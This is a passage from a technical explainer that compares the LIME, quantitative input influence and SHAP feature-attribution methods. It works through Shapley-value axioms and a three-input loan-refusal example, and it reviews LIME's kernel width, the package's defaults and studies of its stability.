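# LIME, quantitative input influence and SHAP: how they attribute a model's output to its inputs, and why they disagree

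## What it means to say that an input drove a prediction

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each input a number for how much it contributed. The list of numbers is the attribution. For example, if a loan model's inputs are an applicant's debts and payment record, the attribution would show how much each contributed to a refusal.

Three families of methods produce such lists without looking inside the model. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour near one case. Quantitative input influence (QII) replaces inputs with random values and records what changes. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the output among the inputs with a formula from game theory. These methods can return different numbers for the same model and case, and often each list is a correct answer to a slightly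 different question.

### Access, quantity of interest and reference

All three methods need only black-box access to the model. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), who introduced QII in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, take this term from software testing and use it to mean that the person explaining the model controls every input and observes every output. A method that needs nothing more is model-agnostic. One practical advantage, described by Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, is that a user who replaces a model with a better one of a different type can keep the same explanation method and compare how the two models treat the same case. A bank or an auditor can use these methods because it can run the model on thousands of altered applications, but an applicant who has only a refusal letter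 can't.

An attribution is local when it concerns one prediction. People use local attributions because a complicated model rarely has a short overall description. A linear model does, because the same coefficients apply to every case. For other models, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of SHAP, argues that the relationship between inputs and output is easier to describe around a single prediction.

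Datta, Sen and Zick use the term quantity of interest for the property of a model's behaviour that an explanation is about. It might be one applicant's score, the approval rate among women, or the gap in approval rates between two groups. An input can have a large influence on one of these and very little on another, so we can't say how influential income is without specifying the quantity.

Finally, an attribution needs a reference, the case or set of cases with which the explained case is compared. "Why did the model refuse her?" is short for "why did it refuse her when it accepted somebody else?", and the answer depends on who that other person is. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists the usual candidates: a fixed point such as all zeros, the population average, a sample from the training data, or something built for the purpose, such as a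 blurred copy of an image. To explain why person A got one result and person B another, Datta, Sen and Zick recommend replacing A's values with B's.

### Three questions that people put to the numbers

People read attributions as answers to at least three questions: what the model used, what would have changed its output, and what caused the outcome in the world. These questions can easily have different answers.

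In one sense, an input drove a prediction if the model used it to make that prediction. Suppose a bank's file contains each applicant's postcode, but the model ignores it. Changing the postcode never changes the output, so a faithful account of the model gives the postcode an attribution of zero, even if postcode predicts default fairly well, say because people in some districts carry more debt. An auditor needs this kind of attribution to check whether a lender's model relies on a protected characteristic.

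A refused applicant mostly wants to know what would have changed the output. With this applicant in mind, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by attribution and set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time in ranked order. They compared a ranking that credited only inputs the model used with one that also credited inputs correlated with those. Following the first ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more.

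That result was almost guaranteed. For a linear model, the winning attribution is an input's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's log odds of default change when the input is set to its average. Still, an applicant gains nothing by changing an input that the model doesn't use. Even a high-ranked input may be one that applicants can't change. The LendingClub data, for example, included age.

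Some people use a model to investigate what caused an outcome in the world, such as what happened to borrowers or patients. Chen and colleagues give the example of searching for the genes that determine how a cancer responds to a drug. They took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated the drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. Then they fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The ranking that spread credit across correlated genes recovered more of the 40 than the ranking that credited only the genes the model used, though both did better than a random ordering. A biologist would want the dropped genes on the list, because one of them may affect the response. But spreading credit also includes genes that are only correlated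 with a causal one, so the ranking is a reasonable way to choose genes to test in the laboratory but poor evidence that any of them is a cause.

Datta, Sen and Zick call their measures causal, while Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Much of this conflict disappears if we distinguish changing the model's input from changing the applicant's circumstances. Someone with black-box access can experiment on the model by overwriting the debt field on an application form and watching the output. This doesn't test what would happen if the applicant changed their actual debt, since closing an old credit card may reduce debt and shorten the credit history at the same time.

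### A loan refusal that no single change reverses

A loan model with three yes-or-no inputs illustrates the difficulties. The inputs are a missed payment, a short credit history and high debt. The model outputs 1 (refusal) if there is a missed payment, or if a short history and high debt occur together, and 0 (approval) otherwise. The applicant has all three problems and is refused, while the reference applicant has none and gets the loan.

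The natural first test is to change one input at a time and see whether the output changes. If we remove the missed payment, the short history and high debt still produce a refusal. Removing either of the other two inputs also leaves the output at 1, so the test gives each input a score of 0. Taken at face value, these scores mean that none of the inputs drove the refusal.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko give an even smaller example, the expression "1 OR 1". The answer is still 1 if the first value is hidden, so that value seems irrelevant, and by the same reasoning so does the second. They used the example to criticize two earlier general explanation methods, both from 2008, that altered one input at a time. The same kind of redundancy occurs with "and". Datta, Sen and Zick describe a classifier that gives a positive result only to people who are old and have a high income. The result for someone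 young and poor changes only if both inputs change. Writers on causation call this problem overdetermination, and accounts of degrees of responsibility start from it.

The same thing happens with ordinary data. Datta, Sen and Zick trained a classifier on the "adult" dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured how much each input alone influenced each person's classification. For more than half of the 19,537 people they evaluated, no single input had any influence.

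In the loan example, the one-at-a-time test gives a different answer if it starts from the accepted reference applicant and adds one problem at a time. The missed payment alone causes a refusal and neither of the other two problems does, so the result is 1, 0, 0. Starting from the refused applicant and removing one problem at a time gives 0 for all three. A sensible attribution has to take account of the combinations of problems in between.

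### Coalitions and the Shapley value

A coalition is a subset of the inputs that keep the applicant's values while the rest take the reference applicant's values. Three inputs make eight coalitions. The value function v gives the model's expected output for each coalition. With a single reference applicant, no averaging is needed, so v is the model's output for that mix of values.

| Inputs kept at the applicant's values | Output v |
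|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Missed payment | 1 |
| Short history | 0 |
| High debt | 0 |
| Missed payment, short history | 1 |
| Missed payment, high debt | 1 |
| Short history, high debt | 1 |
| All three | 1 |

Now start from the reference applicant and switch the inputs to the applicant's values one by one, in some order. Each input gets credit for the change in output at the moment of its switch. The order plainly matters, since whichever input completes a reason for refusal collects the whole 1 and everything after it collects nothing. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over all possible orders. For input i among n inputs:

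φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders R of [ v(Pᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(R)) ]

Here Pᵢ(R) is the set of inputs that come before i in the order R, and n! is the number of orders, which is six for the loan.

| Order of switching | Missed payment | Short history | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, history, debt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment, debt, history | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| History, payment, debt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt, payment, history | 1 | 0 | 0 |
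| History, debt, payment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Debt, history, payment | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The missed payment triggers the refusal in four of the six orders. In the other two orders it comes last, after short history and high debt have together triggered the refusal. Short history and high debt each trigger it in one order, when they come second, after the other.

An equivalent formula runs over coalitions instead of orders:

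φᵢ = Σ over coalitions S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. The weight is simply the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Neither formula is practical for long lists of inputs if one follows it to the letter. Thirty inputs already make more than a billion coalitions, and so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the average from a random sample of orders.

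The applicant's missed payment has four times the attribution of either other input, but clearing it alone would not get her the loan. She would also have to fix one of the other two. The Shapley value divides the difference between her result and the reference's among the inputs. It does not show which changes would reverse the decision, so people who read it that way will sometimes give bad advice.

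The fractions also depend on the reference. If we compare the same applicant with an accepted applicant who also has a short credit history, the short history gets zero, because the two people don't differ in it. The missed payment and the debt now get 1/2 each, since either alone would turn the reference applicant's acceptance into a refusal. For "1 OR 1", Štrumbelj and Kononenko use a broader reference, averaging the output over all four possible pairs of values. Three of the pairs give 1, so the expected output with nothing known is 3/4. That leaves 1/4 to explain, and each value gets 1/8. Against the single reference "0 OR 0", each would get 1/2.

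### Why this average

Many other averages are possible, and the usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only one with all four of a standard list of properties.

- **Symmetry:** two inputs that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal attributions. Short history and high debt are such a pair.
- **Dummy:** an input that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero. If the loan model ignores postcode, then with a single reference applicant postcode is a dummy.
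- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the difference between the explained output and the reference output. For the loan, 2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1.
- **Additivity:** if a value function is the sum of two others, each input's attribution is the sum of its attributions under the two.

Sobolev's Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, *Shapley value*, gives Shapley's own list as three axioms. The content is the same, because the efficiency axiom is worded to cover dummies too.

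Efficiency rules out some reasonable alternatives to the Shapley value. One is the Banzhaf index, which has also been used to measure voting power and gives every coalition the same weight. In the loan example, it assigns the inputs 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. This ranks them in the same order as the Shapley value does, but the numbers add up to 5/4, when the total to be explained is 1.

Breaking the loan's value function into three pieces shows why the four properties leave only one answer. The first piece scores 1 for any coalition that contains the missed payment, and the second scores 1 for any coalition that contains both short history and high debt. Their sum equals the value function except for the coalition of all three inputs, where it gives 2, so the third piece scores −1 for that coalition alone. This correction is needed because the applicant had two sufficient reasons for one refusal,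 and the first two pieces count both. Symmetry, dummy and efficiency determine how each piece is divided. The missed payment gets all of the first piece, history and debt get 1/2 each from the second, and all three inputs get −1/3 each from the third. By additivity, the missed payment gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 in total, and history and debt get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each. Any value function can be broken up in the same way, so the argument is general. Štrumbelj and Kononenko split the effect of each interaction equally among the inputs that take part in it, and then proved that the totals are Shapley values.

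That proof relies heavily on additivity, the property that people find hardest to justify. Datta, Sen and Zick object that, under additivity, multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant multiplies every influence by the same constant. This objection seems weak, because efficiency already scales the total by that constant, and the Shapley value scales this way whichever axioms one derives it from. *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper that two of the three co-wrote, gives a better reason to doubt additivity. It proves that in its setting, additivity, the dummy property and symmetry together force every influence to zero. Its symmetry property is stronger than Shapley's, since it also treats the values of an input as interchangeable labels. Neither "missed payment" nor "no missed payment" can then serve as the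 reference to measure from. The paper instead proposes a measure that counts how often, across a whole dataset, changing one input alone changes the outcome. If the dataset holds each of the eight possible loan applicants once, changing the missed payment alone changes the outcome for six of them, and changing each of the other inputs alone does so for two. These counts describe the model over all applicants, and they are compatible with a count of zero for the one applicant who has all three problems.

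The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) replaced additivity and the dummy property with strong monotonicity, which requires that if an input adds at least as much to every coalition under one value function as under another, its attribution under the first is at least as large. He proved that the Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient division that meets this condition. Datta, Sen and Zick base their case for the Shapley value on this theorem. Their slightly stricter version of the condition also requires the attribution to be larger if the input adds strictly more to some coalition. The Shapley value meets this version too, because its formula gives every coalition a positive weight.

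Monotonicity implies that if an input adds exactly the same amounts under two value functions, it must get the same attribution under both. Young's argument relies on this consequence. Here is the argument applied to the loan.

1. Let value function B be −1 for all three inputs together and 0 for every other coalition. The inputs are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets −1/3.
2. Let value function A be 1 for any coalition that has the missed payment but not all three inputs, and 0 otherwise. Short history adds the same amounts under A as under B, and so does high debt, so each gets −1/3 again. The total under A is 0, which leaves 2/3 for the missed payment.
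3. The missed payment adds the same amounts under A as in the actual loan, so there too it gets 2/3. History and debt are interchangeable and share the remaining 1/3 equally.

Young stated the theorem for superadditive games, in which two groups with no members in common are always worth at least as much together as they are separately. The loan example isn't superadditive, because the missed payment is worth 1 and the other two inputs together are worth 1, but all three are worth only 1. The theorem still applies, because the proof uses the restriction only to ensure that its auxiliary games are allowed, and without the restriction all games are allowed.

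Shapley's axioms govern how to divide a value function v among the inputs, but they don't determine how to build v. As Chen and colleagues note, an input that the model never uses can get a non-zero Shapley value without breaking any of the axioms, if v lets correlated inputs stand in for each other. The proofs that the Shapley value is the unique fair division of v therefore don't show that v was the right function to divide.

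### Where the methods came from

Lloyd Shapley published his value in game theory in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an advance assessment of a player's prospects in a game. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper with the idea of using it to explain individual predictions. They had already proposed a method in 2009 that went through all subsets of inputs and retrained the classifier for each one. The 2010 paper dropped the retraining and made the link to Shapley. LIME and QII both appeared in 2016. QII's preferred way of combining influences was the Shapley value, while LIME used no game theory. In November of that year, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* extended Štrumbelj's method into a common framework for several existing explanation methods,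 and Lundberg and Lee's SHAP followed in 2017.

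## Fitting a simple local model around the prediction with LIME

LIME explains a prediction by running the model on many altered copies of the case and fitting a simple formula, called a surrogate model, to the outputs. The formula's coefficients are the attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They used a linear formula, which only has to fit well near the original case.

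### The algorithm

LIME describes the case in terms people can understand, which may differ from the model's own inputs. A text classifier may turn a document into long vectors of numbers, but LIME treats each word as an input that is either on (present) or off (absent). For a photograph, the inputs are superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), and LIME switches a patch off by greying it out. In the loan example, an input is on if it has the refused applicant's value and off if it has the reference applicant's.

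LIME then looks for the surrogate that minimizes

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the model, x is the case and G is the family of surrogates to choose from. L measures how badly the surrogate g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear surrogates. They set Ω to zero if at most K coefficients are non-zero and to infinity otherwise, so nobody has to read more than K numbers. Their loss is a weighted squared error:

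L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered cases. For each one, z′ is the list of on and off values, z is the corresponding input to the model, and D is the distance between z and x. The locality kernel πₓ gives more weight to errors on nearby cases, and its width σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance.

The procedure has five steps.

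1. Pick at random how many inputs to keep on, then pick at random which ones.
2. Build the altered case, run the model on it and record the output.
3. Compute the case's weight from the kernel.
4. After N altered cases, choose K inputs with the Lasso, a regression that penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to zero. Relaxing the penalty lets inputs in gradually until there are K.
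5. Fit the coefficients of those K inputs again by weighted least squares, without the penalty.

LIME uses the Lasso as a shortcut, since finding the best K inputs exactly could mean trying every set of K. Running the model takes most of the remaining time. With 5,000 altered cases, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining a prediction from Inception, Google's image network, took around ten minutes.

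A list of which inputs are on or off cannot describe some model behaviour. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", it is responding to the colour of the whole picture, which no selection of patches can express. The model may also be too nonlinear near the case being explained for a linear formula to approximate it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how closely the surrogate matches the model on the altered cases and showing the result to the user.

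### What the software does with tables

The paper's experiments use text and images. The Python package, lime, also handles tables, and its documented defaults differ from the published algorithm at almost every step.

| Step | Published algorithm | Package default for tables |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "on" | The word or patch is present | The value is in the same quartile or category as the applicant's |
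| Replacement for an input | Deletion, or grey for images | A random value that follows the training data |
| Kernel width | Cross-validation in the simulated experiments | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Altered cases | 15,000 in the simulated experiments | 5,000 |
| Choice of inputs | Lasso | Forward selection for up to six inputs, largest weights for more |
| Final fit | Least squares | Ridge regression |

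Forward selection adds inputs to the surrogate one by one, and ridge regression penalizes the squares of the coefficients. With thousands of altered cases and an ordinary kernel width, the ridge penalty makes almost no difference.

The quartiles matter much more. The package cuts each numerical column into four bins, each holding about a quarter of the training data, then records only whether a value falls in the applicant's bin. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that two applicants who share all their bins get the same list, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different scores. The lists can also differ considerably for two almost identical applicants on either side of a bin boundary. The package also draws each column separately, so the altered cases do not preserve correlations between columns.

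The default kernel is less local than the method's name suggests. Garreau and von Luxburg describe the squared distance as the number of inputs that fall outside the applicant's bins, which the kernel divides by twice the squared width. At the documented width, a case with every input changed gets about 41% of the weight of the unaltered case, however many columns there are. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as the square root of the product of 0.75 and the number of columns, which raises the figure to 51%. Such distant cases are common because each randomly drawn value has only about one chance in four of landing in the applicant's bin.

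### Kernel width in the loan example

Three yes-or-no inputs make only eight on/off lists, so we can run the loan model on all of them instead of sampling. We keep all three inputs, apply no penalty and let the squared distance be the number of inputs switched off. With w = exp(−1/σ²), the refused applicant has weight 1, a case with one problem removed has weight w, a case with two removed has weight w², and the reference applicant has weight w³.

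With these weights, each input is on for a share q = 1/(1 + w) of the total weight, whether the other two are on or off. Its least-squares coefficient is then the weighted average output when it is on minus the weighted average when it is off.

- **Missed payment:** when it is on, the model always refuses, so the average is 1. When it is off, the model refuses only if the other two are both on, so the average is q². The coefficient is 1 − q².
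- **Short history:** when it is on, the model refuses unless the other two are both off, so the average is 1 − (1 − q)². When it is off, the model refuses only if there is a missed payment, so the average is q. The coefficient is q(1 − q).
- **High debt:** the calculation is the same as for short history.

| Kernel width σ | q | Missed payment | Short history | High debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
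| Unlimited | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.20 | 2/3 | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 3/4 | 0.4375 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.8125 |
| Approaching 0 | approaching 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the Banzhaf index from the previous section, because with an unlimited width all eight cases count equally. For photographs, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) similarly proves that, with a wide kernel, a patch's coefficient is proportional to the model's average output with the patch on minus its average output over all the altered images. The same relationship holds in the loan example. The model's average output is 5/8 overall, 1 with the missed payment on and 3/4 with short history on. The differences from the overall average are 3/8 and 1/8, and doubling them gives the coefficients 0.75 and 0.25.

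As the kernel narrows, the fit depends more and more on the applicant and the three cases that differ from her in one input. The model refuses all four, so the coefficients shrink to zero, the same result as the one-at-a-time test. Garreau and von Luxburg state that the coefficients vanish for every model as the width goes to zero. This seems too strong for an unpenalized fit, because their formula for a linear model doesn't contain the width. In general, each coefficient approaches the effect of changing that input alone, which is zero for this applicant. The software's ridge penalty, however, does push every coefficient towards zero once the altered cases have hardly any weight.

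The example gives no basis for choosing a width, and a modest change can matter. The function *gaussian_kernel*, from an R package for local surrogates, fixes σ at 1 and would give the missed payment 0.47, against 0.75 with no kernel. The surrogate's fit doesn't settle the choice either. The Python package reports it as R², the share of the weighted variation in output that the surrogate accounts for, which falls from 0.73 at unlimited width to 0.50 at a width of 0.95. The narrower neighbourhood contains mostly refusals, so little variation is left and the linear formula captures a smaller share of it, even though a narrower neighbourhood ought to be easier to describe.

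LIME also lacks the efficiency property. Its coefficients add up to the difference between the surrogate's outputs for the two applicants, which needn't equal the difference between the model's outputs. At unlimited width, the surrogate gives the refused applicant 1.25, although the loan model never outputs more than 1. The coefficients in the second row add up to exactly 1 only by coincidence, for this model and width, and they still differ from the Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. No width gives those values, because the missed payment's coefficient is always between two and three times that of short history, while its Shapley value is four times that of short history. SHAP obtains the Shapley values from a similar regression by weighting the cases differently.

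We could have predicted this failure from the axioms. Without the penalty and the limit of K inputs, the fit on these eight cases satisfies the other three axioms but doesn't return the Shapley value, which is the only attribution that satisfies all four. A coefficient of 0.4375 therefore doesn't mean that the missed payment accounts for 44% of the refusal.

### Whether people can use the lists

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose relevant inputs they already knew, and also studied whether its lists help people judge a model. One study used the 20 newsgroups collection, a standard set of posts from internet discussion groups. A classifier trained to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94.0% of the held-out posts right. LIME's lists included words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22%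 of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

The researchers removed many such words by hand and trained a second classifier. It was less accurate than the original on the held-out posts, at 88.6%, but more accurate on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, at 69.0% against 57.3%. Choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

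Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, then judged which classifier would do better in the real world. They knew the basics of religion and weren't machine-learning experts. They saw up to six documents, with explanations of at most six words from each classifier side by side. Each of four groups of 100 workers saw a different combination of explanation method and document selection. The explanations came either from LIME or from a greedy method that keeps removing the most influential word until the prediction changes. The documents were chosen either at random or by "submodular pick", a procedure that looks for documents whose explanations together cover the most important words.

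People in all four groups were good at identifying the better classifier. LIME beat the greedy method with both ways of choosing documents, and submodular pick beat random choice. The greedy lists also worked well, which suggests that much of the benefit came from seeing influential words at all, but no group saw the documents without an explanation.

In a follow-up, workers looked at LIME's lists for the worse classifier and marked words to delete before retraining. Ten people did the first round, five more worked on each resulting classifier, and after a third round there were 250 classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, and each classifier took about 11 minutes of work. This is stronger evidence than asking people which model they prefer, because they had to act on the lists and retraining showed whether their deletions helped.

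In the best-known study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

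| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and the highlighted snow plausibly caused most of it. But the same students answered twice, and there was no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without the highlights. Nearly half had already noticed the snow, which the two mistakes made fairly easy to spot. The test also used only one flaw, which fits within a patch of the image. Students shown a misleading highlight might have been just as confident, but the study didn't test this.

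### When two runs disagree

Because LIME alters cases at random, two runs on the same case can return different coefficients or even select different inputs. *Regional Explanations* (2026) cites five studies, published from 2018 to 2021, on this instability and related problems such as the choice of kernel width. The kernel reduces the influence of distant cases, but a narrow one leaves few cases with much weight, which makes the noise worse. This weakens Ribeiro and colleagues' earlier claim that LIME is fairly robust to sampling noise because the kernel weights the samples.

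Drawing more samples makes LIME's coefficients vary less between runs, but runs can still disagree about the order of inputs that are tied in the model. Suppose we explain the loan refusal by drawing on/off lists at random with equal weights instead of running all eight. The standard error of each coefficient is about 0.05 with 100 draws and about 0.007 with 5,000. Short history and high debt have equal coefficients, though, so either is equally likely to rank higher in any run, however many samples we draw. If we ask for only two inputs, half the runs will list the missed payment with short history and the other half will list it with high debt.

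For LIME's default method for tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of altered cases grows, and they derived a formula for those values. The number of cases their proof requires rises steeply as the kernel narrows. They recommend using a wide kernel and as many altered cases as is practical.

LIME's coefficients can mislead even with enough samples for them to settle. In an earlier analysis of a simplified version of LIME, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) used the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further inputs that the model ignores. At a width of 1, LIME correctly gave the eight unused inputs coefficients of about zero, but it gave x₁ and x₂ coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1, although both matter equally to the model. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ disappeared. The width could cancel a linear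 effect because this version measured distance using the inputs' actual values.

For a linear model, the width has no effect on the default software's coefficients, but the software's bins can cause a similar problem. An input's coefficient is the model's slope times the difference between the average value in the case's bin and the mean of the other bins' averages. Suppose an input ranges evenly from −10 to 10 and the case is just above zero. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the coefficient is 3.3 times the slope. If the case were just below zero, the coefficient would be −3.3 times the slope. With five bins, the case is in the middle one and the coefficient is zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg switched from four bins to five for a linear model with ten inputs, essentially the whole explanation disappeared.

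Zero is a reasonable answer for an input near its average if the average is the reference, though they count this as a defect. The larger problem is that, with four bins, a tiny change in the input can flip the sign of a sizeable coefficient. For non-linear models, changing the width can also flip signs. Garreau and von Luxburg found that, for a model trained on measurements of wine, one input counted for the prediction at some widths and against it at others.

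A user can check for sampling noise by rerunning LIME with different random draws and comparing the results. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages Spearman's rank correlation, a measure of agreement between two orderings, over all pairs of runs. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and compared the rankings of the top ten patches using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Plain LIME averaged 0.889, compared with 0.852 and 0.723 for the two variants tested. The default rankings can therefore be fairly repeatable for images.

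The check doesn't need many runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability estimates for LIME changed little with the number of runs, although five runs made the inputs look too clearly separated on one dataset. The check does need repeating for each new model, because LIME's stability on a dataset with one classifier can be a poor guide to its stability with another. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) measured LIME's stability on the same datasets with two types of classifier, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of about 0.43, compared with 0.88 for the paper's own method.

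Researchers have also changed how LIME samples. *ABLE* (2025) lists GLIME, CALIME and US-LIME among the variants that do so, and defines a stable explanation as one that persists under both a new random seed and a little noise added to the case. *ITL-LIME* (2025) compared several variants by how much the inputs selected in repeated runs overlap, where 1 means that every run selects the same inputs. In one comparison, with a neural network, plain LIME scored 0.79, US-LIME 0.91 and S-LIME 0.97. In another, plain LIME scored 0.87 and Bay-LIME scored 1.

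ITL-LIME itself scored 1 on every dataset and model. This result is largely due to its design, which fits the surrogate to real cases instead of randomly altered ones, so it is little evidence that the selected inputs are the right ones. Fixing the random seed in the Python package also makes every run identical, but it does not reduce the sampling error. For a small table of yes-or-no inputs with a single reference, trying every combination is better than sampling. Twelve such inputs make 4,096 combinations, fewer than the 5,000 cases the package draws by default.

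## Replacing inputs at random with quantitative input influence

Unlike LIME, QII fits no surrogate. Its numbers come directly from how the model's outputs change when random values replace the real ones.

Datta, Sen and Zick introduce the idea with a moving company that uses a model to screen job applicants. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated inputs, so hiring rates alone can't show which one the model relies on. The model approves 20% of women. An analyst replaces every woman's gender with a random value, and the number approved doesn't change. Replacing lifting ability instead increases women's hiring by 20%. The analyst concludes that lifting ability influences the model's approval of women more than gender does.

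### The influence of one input

The calculation starts with a quantity of interest, Q. For a classifier c that outputs 1 or 0, Datta, Sen and Zick use these:

| Quantity of interest | Definition |
|---|---|
| One person's outcome | Probability that c outputs 1 for this person |
| One person's actual classification | Probability that c gives this person the classification they really received |
| A group's outcome | Share of the group for whom c outputs 1 |
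| Group disparity | Absolute difference between that share and the share among everyone else |

US employment practice often compares groups by a ratio instead. Under the "80% rule", the selection rate in a protected group should be at least 80% of the rate outside it. Datta, Sen and Zick use the difference between the two rates because the ratio is unstable when the model approves few people.

The unary influence of input i is the change in Q when we replace that input alone:

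ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

X stands for the real inputs, and X₋ᵢUᵢ for the same inputs with input i replaced by a random value Uᵢ. This value follows the input's overall distribution in the data and does not depend on the person's other inputs, so this is a form of marginal removal. A positive influence means that Q is higher with the real values of input i than with random ones.

If Q is a person's actual classification, the unary influence is the probability that randomly replacing the input changes it. Averaging this over everyone gives the average QII, which counts changes in both directions. In a group's approval rate, such changes can cancel out. If randomizing gender gets ten women approved and ten other women refused, gender has zero influence on women's approval rate, although the model uses it. The moving company's analyst would need the average QII, or something like it, to rule out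 this kind of cancellation.

Unary influence fails when no single input is decisive, as happened for more than half of the people in the Adult income data. Because the replacements come from the whole dataset, a zero for one of these people means that, apart from sampling error, no value the input takes in the data would have changed the classification. The refused loan applicant's three unary influences are also all 0, whatever values we draw.

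### Sets of inputs

To deal with this, Datta, Sen and Zick replace several inputs at once. The influence of a set S is

ι(S) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ₛUₛ)

where Uₛ holds random values for all the inputs in S. The marginal influence of input i is what it adds to a set that we are already replacing:

ι(i, S) = ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S)

In the loan example, we replace the refused applicant's values with the reference applicant's. A set of inputs then has an influence of 1 if it contains the missed payment and at least one other input, and 0 otherwise. High debt has a marginal influence of 1 when added to the missed payment, but 0 when added to short history, because the missed payment is not replaced and still causes a refusal.

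An input therefore has many marginal influences, one for each set it can join. Datta, Sen and Zick combine them with the Shapley value, which gives 2/3 for the missed payment and 1/6 for each of the other inputs. We got the same numbers earlier by adding the refused applicant's problems to the reference applicant. QII removes those problems from the refused applicant instead, but this gives the same result because the Shapley value averages over all orders, and each order of removal is an order of addition reversed.

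Drawing replacements at random changes the attributions. Suppose that the eight possible applicants are equally common and we draw replacements from them. The model refuses five of the eight, so replacing all three inputs reverses the refusal with probability 3/8, which is the total to divide among the inputs. Replacing the missed payment and either of the other inputs reverses it with probability 1/4, and no other set has any influence. The Shapley values are 5/24 for the missed payment and 2/24 for each of the others. The missed payment's share of the total falls from 67% to 56%, although the model and the applicant are the same.

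When QII replaces a set of inputs, it draws all the new values together from their joint distribution, in effect copying them from one real person. This preserves correlations within the set but breaks those between the set and the inputs that stay. Later papers often describe the procedure differently. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes QII as drawing each replaced input separately, which would also break the correlations within the set. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) classifies QII the same way.

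The difference affects results. Merrick and Taly consider a company that hires only men who are good lifters, where 90% of applicants are men and half of all applicants are good lifters. For a man who lifts well, they report QII values of 0.075 for gender and 0.475 for lifting. With joint draws, as in the original definition, the values are 0.05 and 0.45. These match their values for KernelSHAP, a model-agnostic way of estimating SHAP values.

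Either way, lifting gets far more credit than gender, although the model treats the two inputs identically. A random draw replaces "male" with "male" nine times out of ten, so randomizing gender rarely changes the output. QII thus tends to give low influence to values that most people share. That makes sense for explaining why this applicant did better than a typical one, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the company's rule excludes women.

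### Other ways to combine marginal influences

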